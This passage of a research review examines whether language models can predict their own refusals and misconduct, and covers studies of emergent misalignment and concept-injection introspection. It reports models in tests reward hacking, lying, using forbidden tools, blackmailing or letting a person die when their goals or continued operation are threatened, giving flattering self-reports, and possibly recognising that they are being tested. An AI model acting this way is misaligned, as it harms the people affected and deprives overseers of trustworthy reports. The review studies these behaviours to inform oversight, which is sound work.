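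Gondil also claims that truly ambiguous requests are rare, because at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent. But three replies cannot produce a rate in that range. If a model refuses a request half the time, its three replies will split two to one in three cases out of four, and Gondil would then place the request in one of the neighbouring groups. Those groups are not especially small, with 75 of the 300 requests for GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 for each Claude model and 18 for Llama.

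Repeated runs of the same wording would measure ambiguity better. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds and found that replies switched between refusal and compliance on 5 to 12 per cent of prompts at temperature 0 and 12 to 24 per cent at temperature 1, depending on the model. Some of the apparent switches at temperature 0 were mistakes by the model that graded the replies (at least 9 of 81 for one tested model). The real switches limit how accurately either the model or an outsider can predict a single reply.

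When a model reasons in writing before it answers, whether it refuses can also depend on that reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied prompts for which one line of reasoning reliably led to refusal and another to compliance. It restarted a model's reasoning from successive sentences, ten times from each point, to find where the decision to refuse formed. For such prompts, a prediction made before the reasoning starts can only give a probability of refusal.

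### A rule that reads only the harm level

Binder and colleagues had another model predict the same behavior on ordinary tasks, but Gondil did not do this for refusals. Gondil also did not ask what a typical AI assistant would do, a control that researchers have used in work on harmful conduct. The published figures do allow a cruder comparison, with a rule that uses only Gondil's harm level and predicts refusal at levels 4 and 5.

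Gondil gives a refusal rate of 0.3 per cent at level 3 and 57 per cent at level 4, but doesn't name the model. The rates fit Sonnet 4 if it also refused everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2. They would then produce about 236 refusals, and Sonnet 4's sensitivity, criterion and error counts together imply the same number. On these assumptions, the errors compare as follows.

| Harm level | Replies | Share refused | Errors by the rule | Errors by Sonnet 4 |
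|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 0.3% | 1 | 27 |
| 4 | 150 | 57% | 64 | 31 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 450 | none at 1 and 2, all at 5 (assumed) | 0 | 5 |
| All | 900 | 26% | 65 | 63 |

The rule is right about 93 per cent of the time, the same as Sonnet 4. It relies on a little hindsight, because setting the cutoff at level 4 requires knowing that refusals outnumber compliance there, but a person could learn that from a few replies. Sonnet 4.5's figures imply a similar number of refusals. If they fall at the same levels, the rule would again be right about 93 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5's own predictions would be about three points more accurate. The comparison is not possible for GPT-5.2, because its 360 refusals outnumber the 300 replies at levels 4 and 5, so it must have refused at least 60 milder requests.

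At level 4, Sonnet 4 made half as many errors as the rule, a difference that the totals don't show. The rule can only predict "refuse" for every request at that level, while Sonnet 4 correctly predicted compliance for a little over half of the requests it answered and missed at most three refusals. It must have used finer information than the five harm levels. That information could be about its own tendency to refuse, but it could equally come from a closer reading of the requests, because requests within a level differ in how dangerous they are and a second model could detect those differences too.

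Sonnet 4's mistakes are some evidence for the second explanation. In nearly all of them, it predicted that it would refuse a request that it then answered. Gondil reports that the harm rating a model gives is the strongest predictor of its errors, although the correlation is modest (0.27). Gondil suggests that models recognise level 4 requests as harmful but have a higher threshold for refusing than they predict. A model would make the same mistakes if it judged the request and then assumed that AI assistants generally refuse harmful ones. Gondil's conclusion that safety training gives models "partially accessible representations of harm" may well be correct, but harmfulness is a property of the request, and a model can recognise it without knowing its own threshold for refusing.

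Gondil's data could support a better test without new experiments. All four models predicted their replies to the same 300 requests and then replied to them, so one could score each model's predictions against the other models' replies. If GPT-5.2's predictions matched Sonnet 4's behaviour as well as Sonnet 4's own did, there would be no sign of privileged access. GPT-5.2 refused about 50% more requests than Sonnet 4, so the models differ enough for this comparison to be informative.

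Much simpler tools can also predict many refusals without asking the model. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. The classifier was right on 76 per cent of 985 hand-labelled questions. The questions came from a collection of insincere Quora posts, so the score is not comparable with Gondil's.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

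A prediction could be useful whether or not it is introspective. Gondil proposes that developers trust a model's confident predictions and send the others to human reviewers. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85.4 per cent of its predictions, and 98.3 per cent of those were right. Reviewers would have received the remaining cases, about 131 of 900, which contained 26 of the model's 39 errors.

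The other models' confidence was less useful:

- Sonnet 4 reached 96.4 per cent accuracy at top confidence, but reviewers would have had to read more than a third of all cases.
- GPT-5.2 was top-confident in 80 of its 100 errors. Referring the rest would have raised its accuracy only from 88.9 to 89.8 per cent.
- Llama was less accurate at top confidence (76.3 per cent) than overall. Its less confident predictions were right about 94 per cent of the time, so the scheme would have sent reviewers the wrong cases.

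The evidence for the proposal therefore comes from only one of the four models, and a developer would need to test each new model before relying on its confidence. The share of cases that reviewers see would also change with the mix of requests, since ordinary users ask far fewer dangerous questions than Gondil did.

Accuracy also treats all errors as equally serious, but an overseer would not. A model that predicts compliance and then refuses does little harm, while one that predicts a refusal and then answers gives a false sense of security to anyone who relied on the prediction. The second error was by far Sonnet 4's most common. The test also counts it as a success when a model correctly predicts that it will help with something dangerous, and if the model made that prediction with top confidence, the case would never reach a reviewer.

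### Stated rules and stated preferences

Developers might also ask a model for its general policy rather than for a prediction about one request. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, did this with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o4-mini. For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked the models when they would refuse, when they would comply and whether the framing of a request mattered, then compared these stated rules with the models' replies to harmful prompts.

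The replies matched the stated rules 80 per cent of the time for o4-mini, 55 per cent for GPT-4.1, 29 per cent for DeepSeek and 25 per cent for Llama. DeepSeek and Llama stated rules of absolute refusal in more than three quarters of the categories. For example, DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it complied with all ten, including one for a post promoting Hinduism. For 13 categories, o4-mini gave no usable description of its policy, and in some cases it declined to share one.

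These scores look far worse than Gondil's, but they measure something different. All the mismatches came from prompts on which Mittal took every type of stated rule to predict a refusal, so the score largely reflects how often a model refuses. Most of the prompts were also versions of 450 originals altered by, for example, translation or misspelling. GPT-4.1 refused 67 per cent of the originals but only 23 per cent of the altered versions. Mittal also counted a request as refused if the cloud provider's filter blocked it before it reached the model, which could have raised o4-mini's score. Mittal acknowledges that pressing the models for precise rules may have led them to make more absolute claims than they otherwise would. Still, these problems don't easily explain the overstatement by DeepSeek and Llama, which refused only 66 and 56 per cent of the unaltered prompts. Llama 3.1 and Sonnet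 4 erred in the same direction, predicting more refusals than they made.

Refusals can also depend on factors unrelated to harm. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five unnamed models from two companies. They had each model choose between every pair of 72 entities a user might donate to, and ranked the entities by its choices. In separate conversations, they asked which of two entities a user should give money to, repeating the question up to 100 times until the model answered. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they had ranked low. Correlations between the preference and refusal rankings ranged from 0.57 to 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order.

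The pattern was less consistent on another task. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models never refused. Of the other three, one refused more often for entities it ranked low (0.69), one refused more often for entities it ranked high (−0.54), and one showed no significant relationship. In some replies, the models objected to cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that the cause was their preference for or against the entity.

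Slama and colleagues report only correlations, and suggest that the preferences probably reflect associations learned in training. They did not ask the models to predict their refusals, so the study does not test self-prediction. But its requests would suit such a test better than requests graded by harm. Asking for advice on a donation is equally harmless whichever entity is involved, so an outsider could not predict the refusals from the danger of the request. A model that knew its own tendencies could show this by predicting them.

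## Describing one's own harmful conduct

Developers would also like to ask a model whether it would do harmful things, such as lie under pressure or misuse a tool during a long task. Staging these situations is expensive, so reliable answers would save a lot of testing. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such answers with measured behaviour and used several controls that Gondil's study of refusals lacked.

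### Nine evaluations and a noise ceiling

Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour in nine evaluations. Four of them concern serious misconduct:

- **Misuse:** an agent under growing pressure can use a forbidden tool that works as well as the permitted one.
- **Lying:** instructions press a model to contradict something it affirmed when asked neutrally.
- **Reward hacking:** an exam shows the points for each option, and the option with the most points is one the model believes to be wrong.
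- **Agentic misalignment:** an agent can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, usually because something threatens its goals or its continued operation.

The others cover demographic bias in decisions such as those on loans and parole, sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user objects), breaking an airline's rules for a pushy customer, transferring that customer to a human, and accuracy on exam questions.

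Each evaluation measures how often a model takes an action under several conditions. For sycophancy, the conditions are exam subjects, and the action is giving up a correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked models in how many of 100 such situations they would take the action, then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 means no relationship. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts where it behaves worse, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall, and a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

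The twelve entries were six small and mid-sized models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

Since every measured rate comes from a limited number of trials, even a perfect predictor would score below 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for each model and evaluation by simulating repeated measurements. They excluded combinations in which chance outweighed real variation or the model's behaviour never varied.

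### Four controls

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their self-reports correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any exam subject. When the models saw the exact test items, the correlation rose to 0.24, typically about 27 per cent of the noise ceiling.

That improvement could come from introspection, with a model shown the item working out internally what it would do, or from knowing how AI assistants tend to respond to such items. To tell these apart, Blandfort and Pawar first asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". With the items shown, these answers predicted the model's own behaviour at 0.28, no worse than when the question was about the model itself. The description still addressed the model as "you", which might have led it to simulate itself anyway. For the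 six smaller models, they therefore also tested a description in the third person, and the two questions still scored within 0.01 of each other.

Other models' self-reports provided another control. If GPT-5.5's answers reflect GPT-5.5 in particular, they should predict its behaviour better than Llama's answers about Llama do. But the average of the other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour at 0.35, better than its own answers did. Part of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual models' errors. In a fairer one-to-one comparison, models' answers predicted their own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25.

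For a third control, Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its own measured rates on some conditions and asked it to predict the rest. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst, the same record and the model's name. Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 and the models scored 0.19. Because Sonnet 4 might just be a better forecaster, they also had the six smaller models predict from one another's records. The models predicted no better from their own record (0.24) than from another model's (0.25).

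| Information given | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | – |
| Model's record on other conditions | 0.19 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | – |

The last control uses no self-reports and predicts that a model will behave as the other models did on average in the same condition. It reached 0.53. A self-report can be useful without beating this figure, since the control requires measurements of many other models. But a self-report that contains self-knowledge should improve on the control's predictions when combined with it. Descriptions alone added nothing detectable. Self-predictions with the items shown added a little (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that a closer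 reading of the items could produce the same gain without any self-knowledge.

### How much there is to know

A model cannot show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model as

share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, for example, other models would account for 44 per cent of the reliable variation, and the remaining 56 per cent would be specific to this one. The share is an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, because some of that variation may be beyond any model's reach.

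The table covers the six evaluations for which they give a figure, with correlations for predictions made with the test items in view.

| Behaviour | Model-specific share | Model about itself | AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Misuse | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
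| Passing to a human | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Breaking airline rules | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

The results for exam accuracy and reward hacking provide little evidence about introspection, because different models find the same subjects hard and cheat in the same places. Self-knowledge could help much more on the airline tests, and on both of them the question about the model itself outperformed the generic question by 0.20. But other models' self-reports did about as well or better, and each correlation is based on only seven conditions. The items also show only how an episode begins, so a model that knows its own tendencies well might still fail to predict where a long conversation would lead.

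Demographic bias is a better test because it has 33 conditions, much of the variation is specific to each model, and the items include all the information the model will be given for the decision. On this test, a model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general.

Misuse initially looked like an exception because, in the data used to set up the study, models' answers about it fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by 0.21. Blandfort and Pawar recorded in advance their prediction that this advantage would recur on new conditions, but the difference there was −0.11, meaning the answers fitted other models' behaviour better.

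### The flattering bias

Models did give more favourable answers when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, self-reports based on a description were on average 15 percentage points lower than reports about AI agents in general. With the items shown, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is creditable, models rated themselves 7 points above the generic agent, so the bias is not just a tendency to give low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results and present it as descriptive.

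A gap between a model's self-report and its answer about AI agents in general doesn't show which one is wrong. For reward hacking, where the gap was widest at 32 points, self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic answers were 31 points too high. Without the reward-hacking evaluation, the average gap would be about 11 points. For misuse, both answers were far too low, by 42 points for the self-report and 35 for the generic answer. For lying, both were too high once the models saw the items. Overall, asking about a generic agent made the answers less flattering but no closer to the actual rates. From a description alone, the typical error was 27 points for the generic question and 25 for the self-report.

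Models may answer "would you" with a statement of policy. In the check on six smaller models, 72 per cent of self-reports based on a description were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of answers about a generic agent. "I would not" is a natural reply when a model is asked about itself, but an odd one to the question about a generic agent, which asks for a frequency. When Mittal asked DeepSeek and Llama for their rules on refusal, they similarly stated absolute rules that they did not follow.

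More explicit questions made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of its own reward-hacking rate fell from 75 per cent to zero when the description explicitly stated that the test counts choosing a wrong answer for points. Concealment might explain this, so Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model gives the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, without identifying which ones. Researchers then compare totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour to estimate how often the model would engage in it. These estimates were unrelated to the models' actual behaviour, so the technique did not reveal any hidden self-knowledge.

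GPT-5.5 correctly predicted that it would never use a forbidden tool in any of the ten misuse conditions. Its behaviour didn't vary, so Blandfort and Pawar excluded it from the misuse scores, and the correlations don't reflect this prediction. But every other model made the same prediction, and those that remained in the comparison misused a tool about 42 per cent of the time on average. An overseer could not have picked out GPT-5.5 from the predictions alone. GPT-5.5 may also behave differently outside the tests, since Blandfort and Pawar could not rule out that frontier models recognised that they were being tested.

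### Frontier models and ordinary traits

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with the smaller models only on demographic bias, exam accuracy, sycophancy and reward hacking, because several frontier models never misbehaved in the agentic tests. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). When shown the items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. Written reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behaviour, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general.

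The interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), although this could be chance. The study therefore provides no evidence that larger models give better self-reports, but it doesn't rule this out.

Models' self-reports about ordinary traits also match their behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a 300-item questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as unnecessary disclaimers, and compared the answers with 2,500 replies that people had rated. The average correlation was 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, perhaps because length is an unusually obvious property of a reply. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026)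 reports that self-ratings were inconsistently related to behaviour within individual models, and that for several traits a higher self-rating generally went with less of the behaviour. Poor self-description is therefore not limited to harmful conduct, though the incentive to give a flattering answer is probably stronger there.

### Models trained into a habit

Models can do much better at describing a new behaviour that researchers have trained into them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing it in the training data, and then asked the models about themselves. Lindsey gives the example of a model that answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model trained on insecure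 code could also state that the code it writes is insecure.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer a large uncertain reward to a small certain one, another to write code with security flaws, and a third to play a game in which it steers a person into saying a secret word without using the word itself. The researchers asked each model about its habit, mostly with questions that called for very short answers, such as whether it preferred risk or safety, or whether its code was secure. After ordinary fine-tuning, 100 per cent of answers correctly described the preference for risk and 82 per cent the insecure code. For the two secret words tested, the figures were 72 and 68 per cent.

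Bozoukov and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would produce such reports. When they restricted the fine-tuning to a minimal adjustment in one layer, all the answers about risk were still correct, and 85 per cent of the answers about code described it as insecure. Next they added a single steering vector to the original models' activations. All the answers about risk were again correct, and 76 to 87 per cent of the answers about code described it as insecure, depending on how they obtained the vector.

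Lindsey takes such findings as evidence of introspection. He thinks that a model that reports a tendency it acquired this way must be using privileged access to its internals, and that the success of a single vector suggests a mechanism like the one behind concept injection.

The same result has a simpler explanation. A vector that pushes a model's computation towards the idea of risk could make it both choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" when asked for one word. The report would meet Lindsey's requirement of grounding, because it would be accurate and depend on the same change as the behaviour. But it would not show that the model had registered its tendency before putting it into words, just as a model does not show this by saying "love" when researchers are pushing it towards that word. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly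 unrelated directions, and that when they added the risk vector, only 18 to 22 per cent of answers described the code as insecure. They found no general direction for knowing one's own habits, as one would expect if each vector simply promotes its own subject.

### Models that call themselves harmful

Fine-tuning can give a model a preference for risky lotteries, which is not really misconduct, but it can also make a model broadly harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, starts giving harmful replies on unrelated subjects. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether such models can report that they have changed.

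The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to reverse the damage by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten replies to each, and scored only the most harmful reply. The models also rated themselves in four ways: by choosing between labels such as "harmless" and "harmful", giving a number, using an agreement scale, and answering an unrelated question in whichever of two languages represented the label that fit them. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the scores reported here are averages over the three model sizes.

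| Training so far | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | near 0 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 15 model versions. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-ratings match a model's actual state closely enough to serve as a warning sign alongside behavioural tests. But the versions included untouched, damaged and repaired models, so the correlation would be high even if the self-ratings reflected little more than which group a model belonged to.

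The repaired trivia models are the most worrying case. Their harmfulness averaged 0.43, but the full-size GPT-4.1 returned to 0.18, so the two smaller models averaged about 0.56. They had averaged about 0.67 before the repair, so most of the harm remained. Yet the overall average self-rating was 0.14, which means the smaller models rated themselves at most 0.21 on average. The two scales may not match exactly, because one counts only the worst of ten replies. Still, an overseer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair had worked.

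Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper split in a later study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each resulting model whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice picked the misaligned description 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice picked the aligned description every time. Yet in ten tries per question, the model trained on bad security advice gave at least one clearly harmful reply to 97 per cent of the test questions, and the model trained on bad legal advice did so for 92 per cent. The same split appeared, less cleanly, in Llama 3.1 70B.

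These models were also wrong about individual replies. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model a reply it had given and an invented one of opposite character, and asked which it was more likely to produce. The insecure-code model chose its own reply 97 per cent of the time when that reply was harmless and 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful. The financial-advice model chose its own reply 99 per cent of the time when it was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. Each model seems to have chosen the reply that matched its description of itself.

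The insecure-code model may have described itself differently from Bozoukov's, which usually described its code as insecure, because the two studies asked different questions. Bozoukov and colleagues asked about the trained habit itself, while Weckauff and colleagues asked about its wider consequences. A model may be able to identify the habit but not its consequences. The two groups also trained different versions of Qwen, which could explain the difference instead. The form of the question also matters. On the four-part self-rating that Vaugrante and colleagues used, the three models that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code scored 0.36. Models with similar ratings can therefore count as aware of harm in one study and choose the aligned description every time in another.

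Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model that admits to being harmful may be playing a role. Training on harmful advice makes the model behave like a malicious assistant, and such an assistant would call itself malicious if asked. Its answers to a questionnaire about good and evil would then be another example of the training spreading to unrelated subjects. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility. The explanation works less well for the legal and security models, which mostly did not describe themselves as harmful even though their harmful behaviour spread. A preliminary analysis of the activations found nearly unrelated directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment, which would allow one to change without the other.

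### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

An outsider who had seen neither the new training data nor any replies would have no reason to think that a particular copy of GPT-4.1 had become harmful, yet the copy rated itself as harmful. Blandfort and Pawar's controls would struggle to supply that information. It is still unclear whether the report is about the model itself, because neither Vaugrante and colleagues nor Weckauff and colleagues asked their models about AI assistants in general. If a model trained on bad advice described AI assistants in general as equally malicious, the training would have changed its picture of AI assistants, and its self-description along with it.

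The two kinds of study also test for different knowledge. To pass Bozoukov's test, a model needs to report one overall tendency that recent training has moved far from normal. Blandfort and Pawar test whether a model can report in which situations a tendency is stronger, and their score ignores the tendency's overall level. A model could correctly report that it had become reckless without being able to report which gambles it is most likely to take.

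The first fact is plausibly easier to report because of how this kind of fine-tuning works. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) recounts an explanation by Wang and colleagues, in which the fine-tuning acts like a constant steering vector, so the same influence is present when the model chooses a lottery and when it answers a question about itself. A natural tendency to give in on law but not on chemistry isn't constantly present in this way. Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that such a rate exists only in the model's responses across many situations, so no single computation contains it for the model to read off. They also tried to teach models their own rates by fine-tuning, but the gains were narrow.

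If that is right, the two sets of results are compatible, and self-reports should work best for large changes that affect everything a model does. Wang and colleagues found that self-awareness weakened when the trained behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger, which also supports this prediction. Much of the misconduct that worries overseers is similarly conditional. A model that behaves badly only under pressure, or only when it believes nobody is watching, has no constant influence on its behaviour to report when someone calmly asks.

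## Detecting concepts planted in the activations

Researchers can check a model's prediction about its own conduct against what it does, but they can't determine from either what state the model was in. In concept injection, they create the state themselves by adding a steering vector of their choice to the activations, so they can mark the model's report of it right or wrong.

### Lindsey's experiment

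Lindsey picked 50 words at random and made a vector for each in the same way. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average a(other words)

The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves what is specific to bread.

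For the test, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector at the layer it came from, from just before this question to the end of the reply.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model writes "bread" for no reason and then infers from its own text that something is wrong.

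Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Other Claude models did worse, with no clear relation to their general ability. With 50 words, 20 per cent is only about ten successes, and choosing the best settings after trying many somewhat inflates the figure. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one, but a model with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent could also produce that result. Lindsey ran the tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover Anthropic's current models.

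Most trials failed, in ways that depended on the strength of the injection. At low strengths, the model usually detected nothing. Sometimes it denied an injection in words that the injection had clearly influenced, as when the vector for "ocean" produced: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model wrote about the concept instead of reporting an injection. Under the vector for "vegetables", it remarked that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At even higher strengths, it often wrote gibberish.

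A successful detection meets three of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection fairly directly. The report is accurate, it depends on the vector because nothing else differs between trials, and it comes before any text that could reveal the injection. The evidence for the fourth criterion, that the model registers its state before describing it, is only indirect. Other details in a successful reply may be made up. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as overly intense, and Lindsey could not check such details.

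In a variant of the test, Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word while the model read a sentence. He then asked it either to say what word it was thinking of or to copy out the sentence. All the models he compared did both tasks well above chance, so the injection had not simply made them misread the text. But performance depended on small details, and the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

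The models also relied on having the experiment explained to them. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Lindsey also tried vectors with no obvious meaning. The model noticed random vectors only at about four times the usual strength, and even then only 9 in 100 of them. Subtracting a concept's vector worked about as well as adding it, but at twice the strength. In both cases the model named words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words but may have been right that something was there.

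A much larger experiment supports that suspicion. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts and nearly 88,000 injections at various layers and strengths. They scored detection and naming separately and left out garbled or irrelevant replies. The table gives each model's highest detection and naming rates at any layer. Both models detected injections best at layer 30. Llama also named the concepts best at that layer, while Qwen named them best at layer 70.

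| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Said it detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Also named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The second row, not the first, is comparable to Lindsey's 20 per cent. The 53.9 per cent figure is also the top of a wide range. Qwen's detection rate fell to 3.6 per cent at its worst layer, and rates peaked at 36.6 per cent in a later comparison that used the same prompt as a baseline. Because so few trials were run without injection, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 10 per cent for Qwen and 6 per cent for Llama.

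When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. It seems to be Qwen's standard example of a word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97 per cent when asked simply to name a word. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then guesses a likely word.

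The wrong guesses alone can't establish this, and the correct answers also need an explanation. The grader had instructions to be extremely lenient, so it may have accepted guesses that were merely close to the injected concept. Any guesses still marked wrong would then be unrelated to the concept because of how they were graded.

A model that reports detecting a thought might then name the right concept only because the injected vector makes that word more likely. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the middle or later layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often than when the injection continued.

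With injections at earlier layers, up to about layer 40 of 94, the model mentioned the concept just as often as before. These include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald found the best evidence that detection is real, so the result is less decisive than it first appears. Naming could still be a side effect there, because the model can still attend to the activations from the question, which may keep favouring the concept after the injection stops. The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. At the layers with the best evidence for detection, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and 43 words when it was at layer 35, perhaps because the vector takes time to displace "apple".

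In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the concept. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. The word caused no false alarms in trials without an injection, but in trials with one it raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.

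### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, looked for the computation that leads a model to answer "yes" after an injection. Most of the work used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B and vectors for 500 concepts. With an injection at layer 37 of 62, the model reported a thought in about 39 per cent of trials.

To see what happened in between, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate parts of a model and break their activity into many features. A feature is active when a certain pattern is present, and its label comes from the texts that activate it most. Two groups of features mattered for detection:

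- **Gate features** sit mainly in the later layers and push the answer towards "no". Many are active just before or during negative answers in ordinary text. They are most active when nothing has been injected.
- **Evidence carriers** sit mainly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in a particular direction, and suppresses the gates.

The model therefore answers "no" unless enough evidence carriers are active to suppress the gates. Setting the 200 strongest gate features back to the values they have without an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Giving these features their injected values in trials without an injection made the model claim to detect a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The gates are therefore a large part of the mechanism but not all of it.

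There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, so switching off a few made little difference to the answer. Switching off all those connected to the strongest gate roughly doubled the gate's activity. Some carriers respond to one subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal text. Because many different carriers suppress the same gates, the result is much the same whichever concept the researchers inject, as one would expect if detection is content-agnostic.

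To measure naming separately, the study began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Gemma then named the concept 57.7 per cent of the time. Resetting the gate features removed most of the detection but lowered naming only to 46.2 per cent. Naming improved as the injection moved to later layers, whereas detection was best at middle layers. The two abilities evidently rely on largely different parts of the network.

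### Which stage of training produces it

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, with or without an injection. To find out when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released copies from successive training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses pairs of replies to teach it to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

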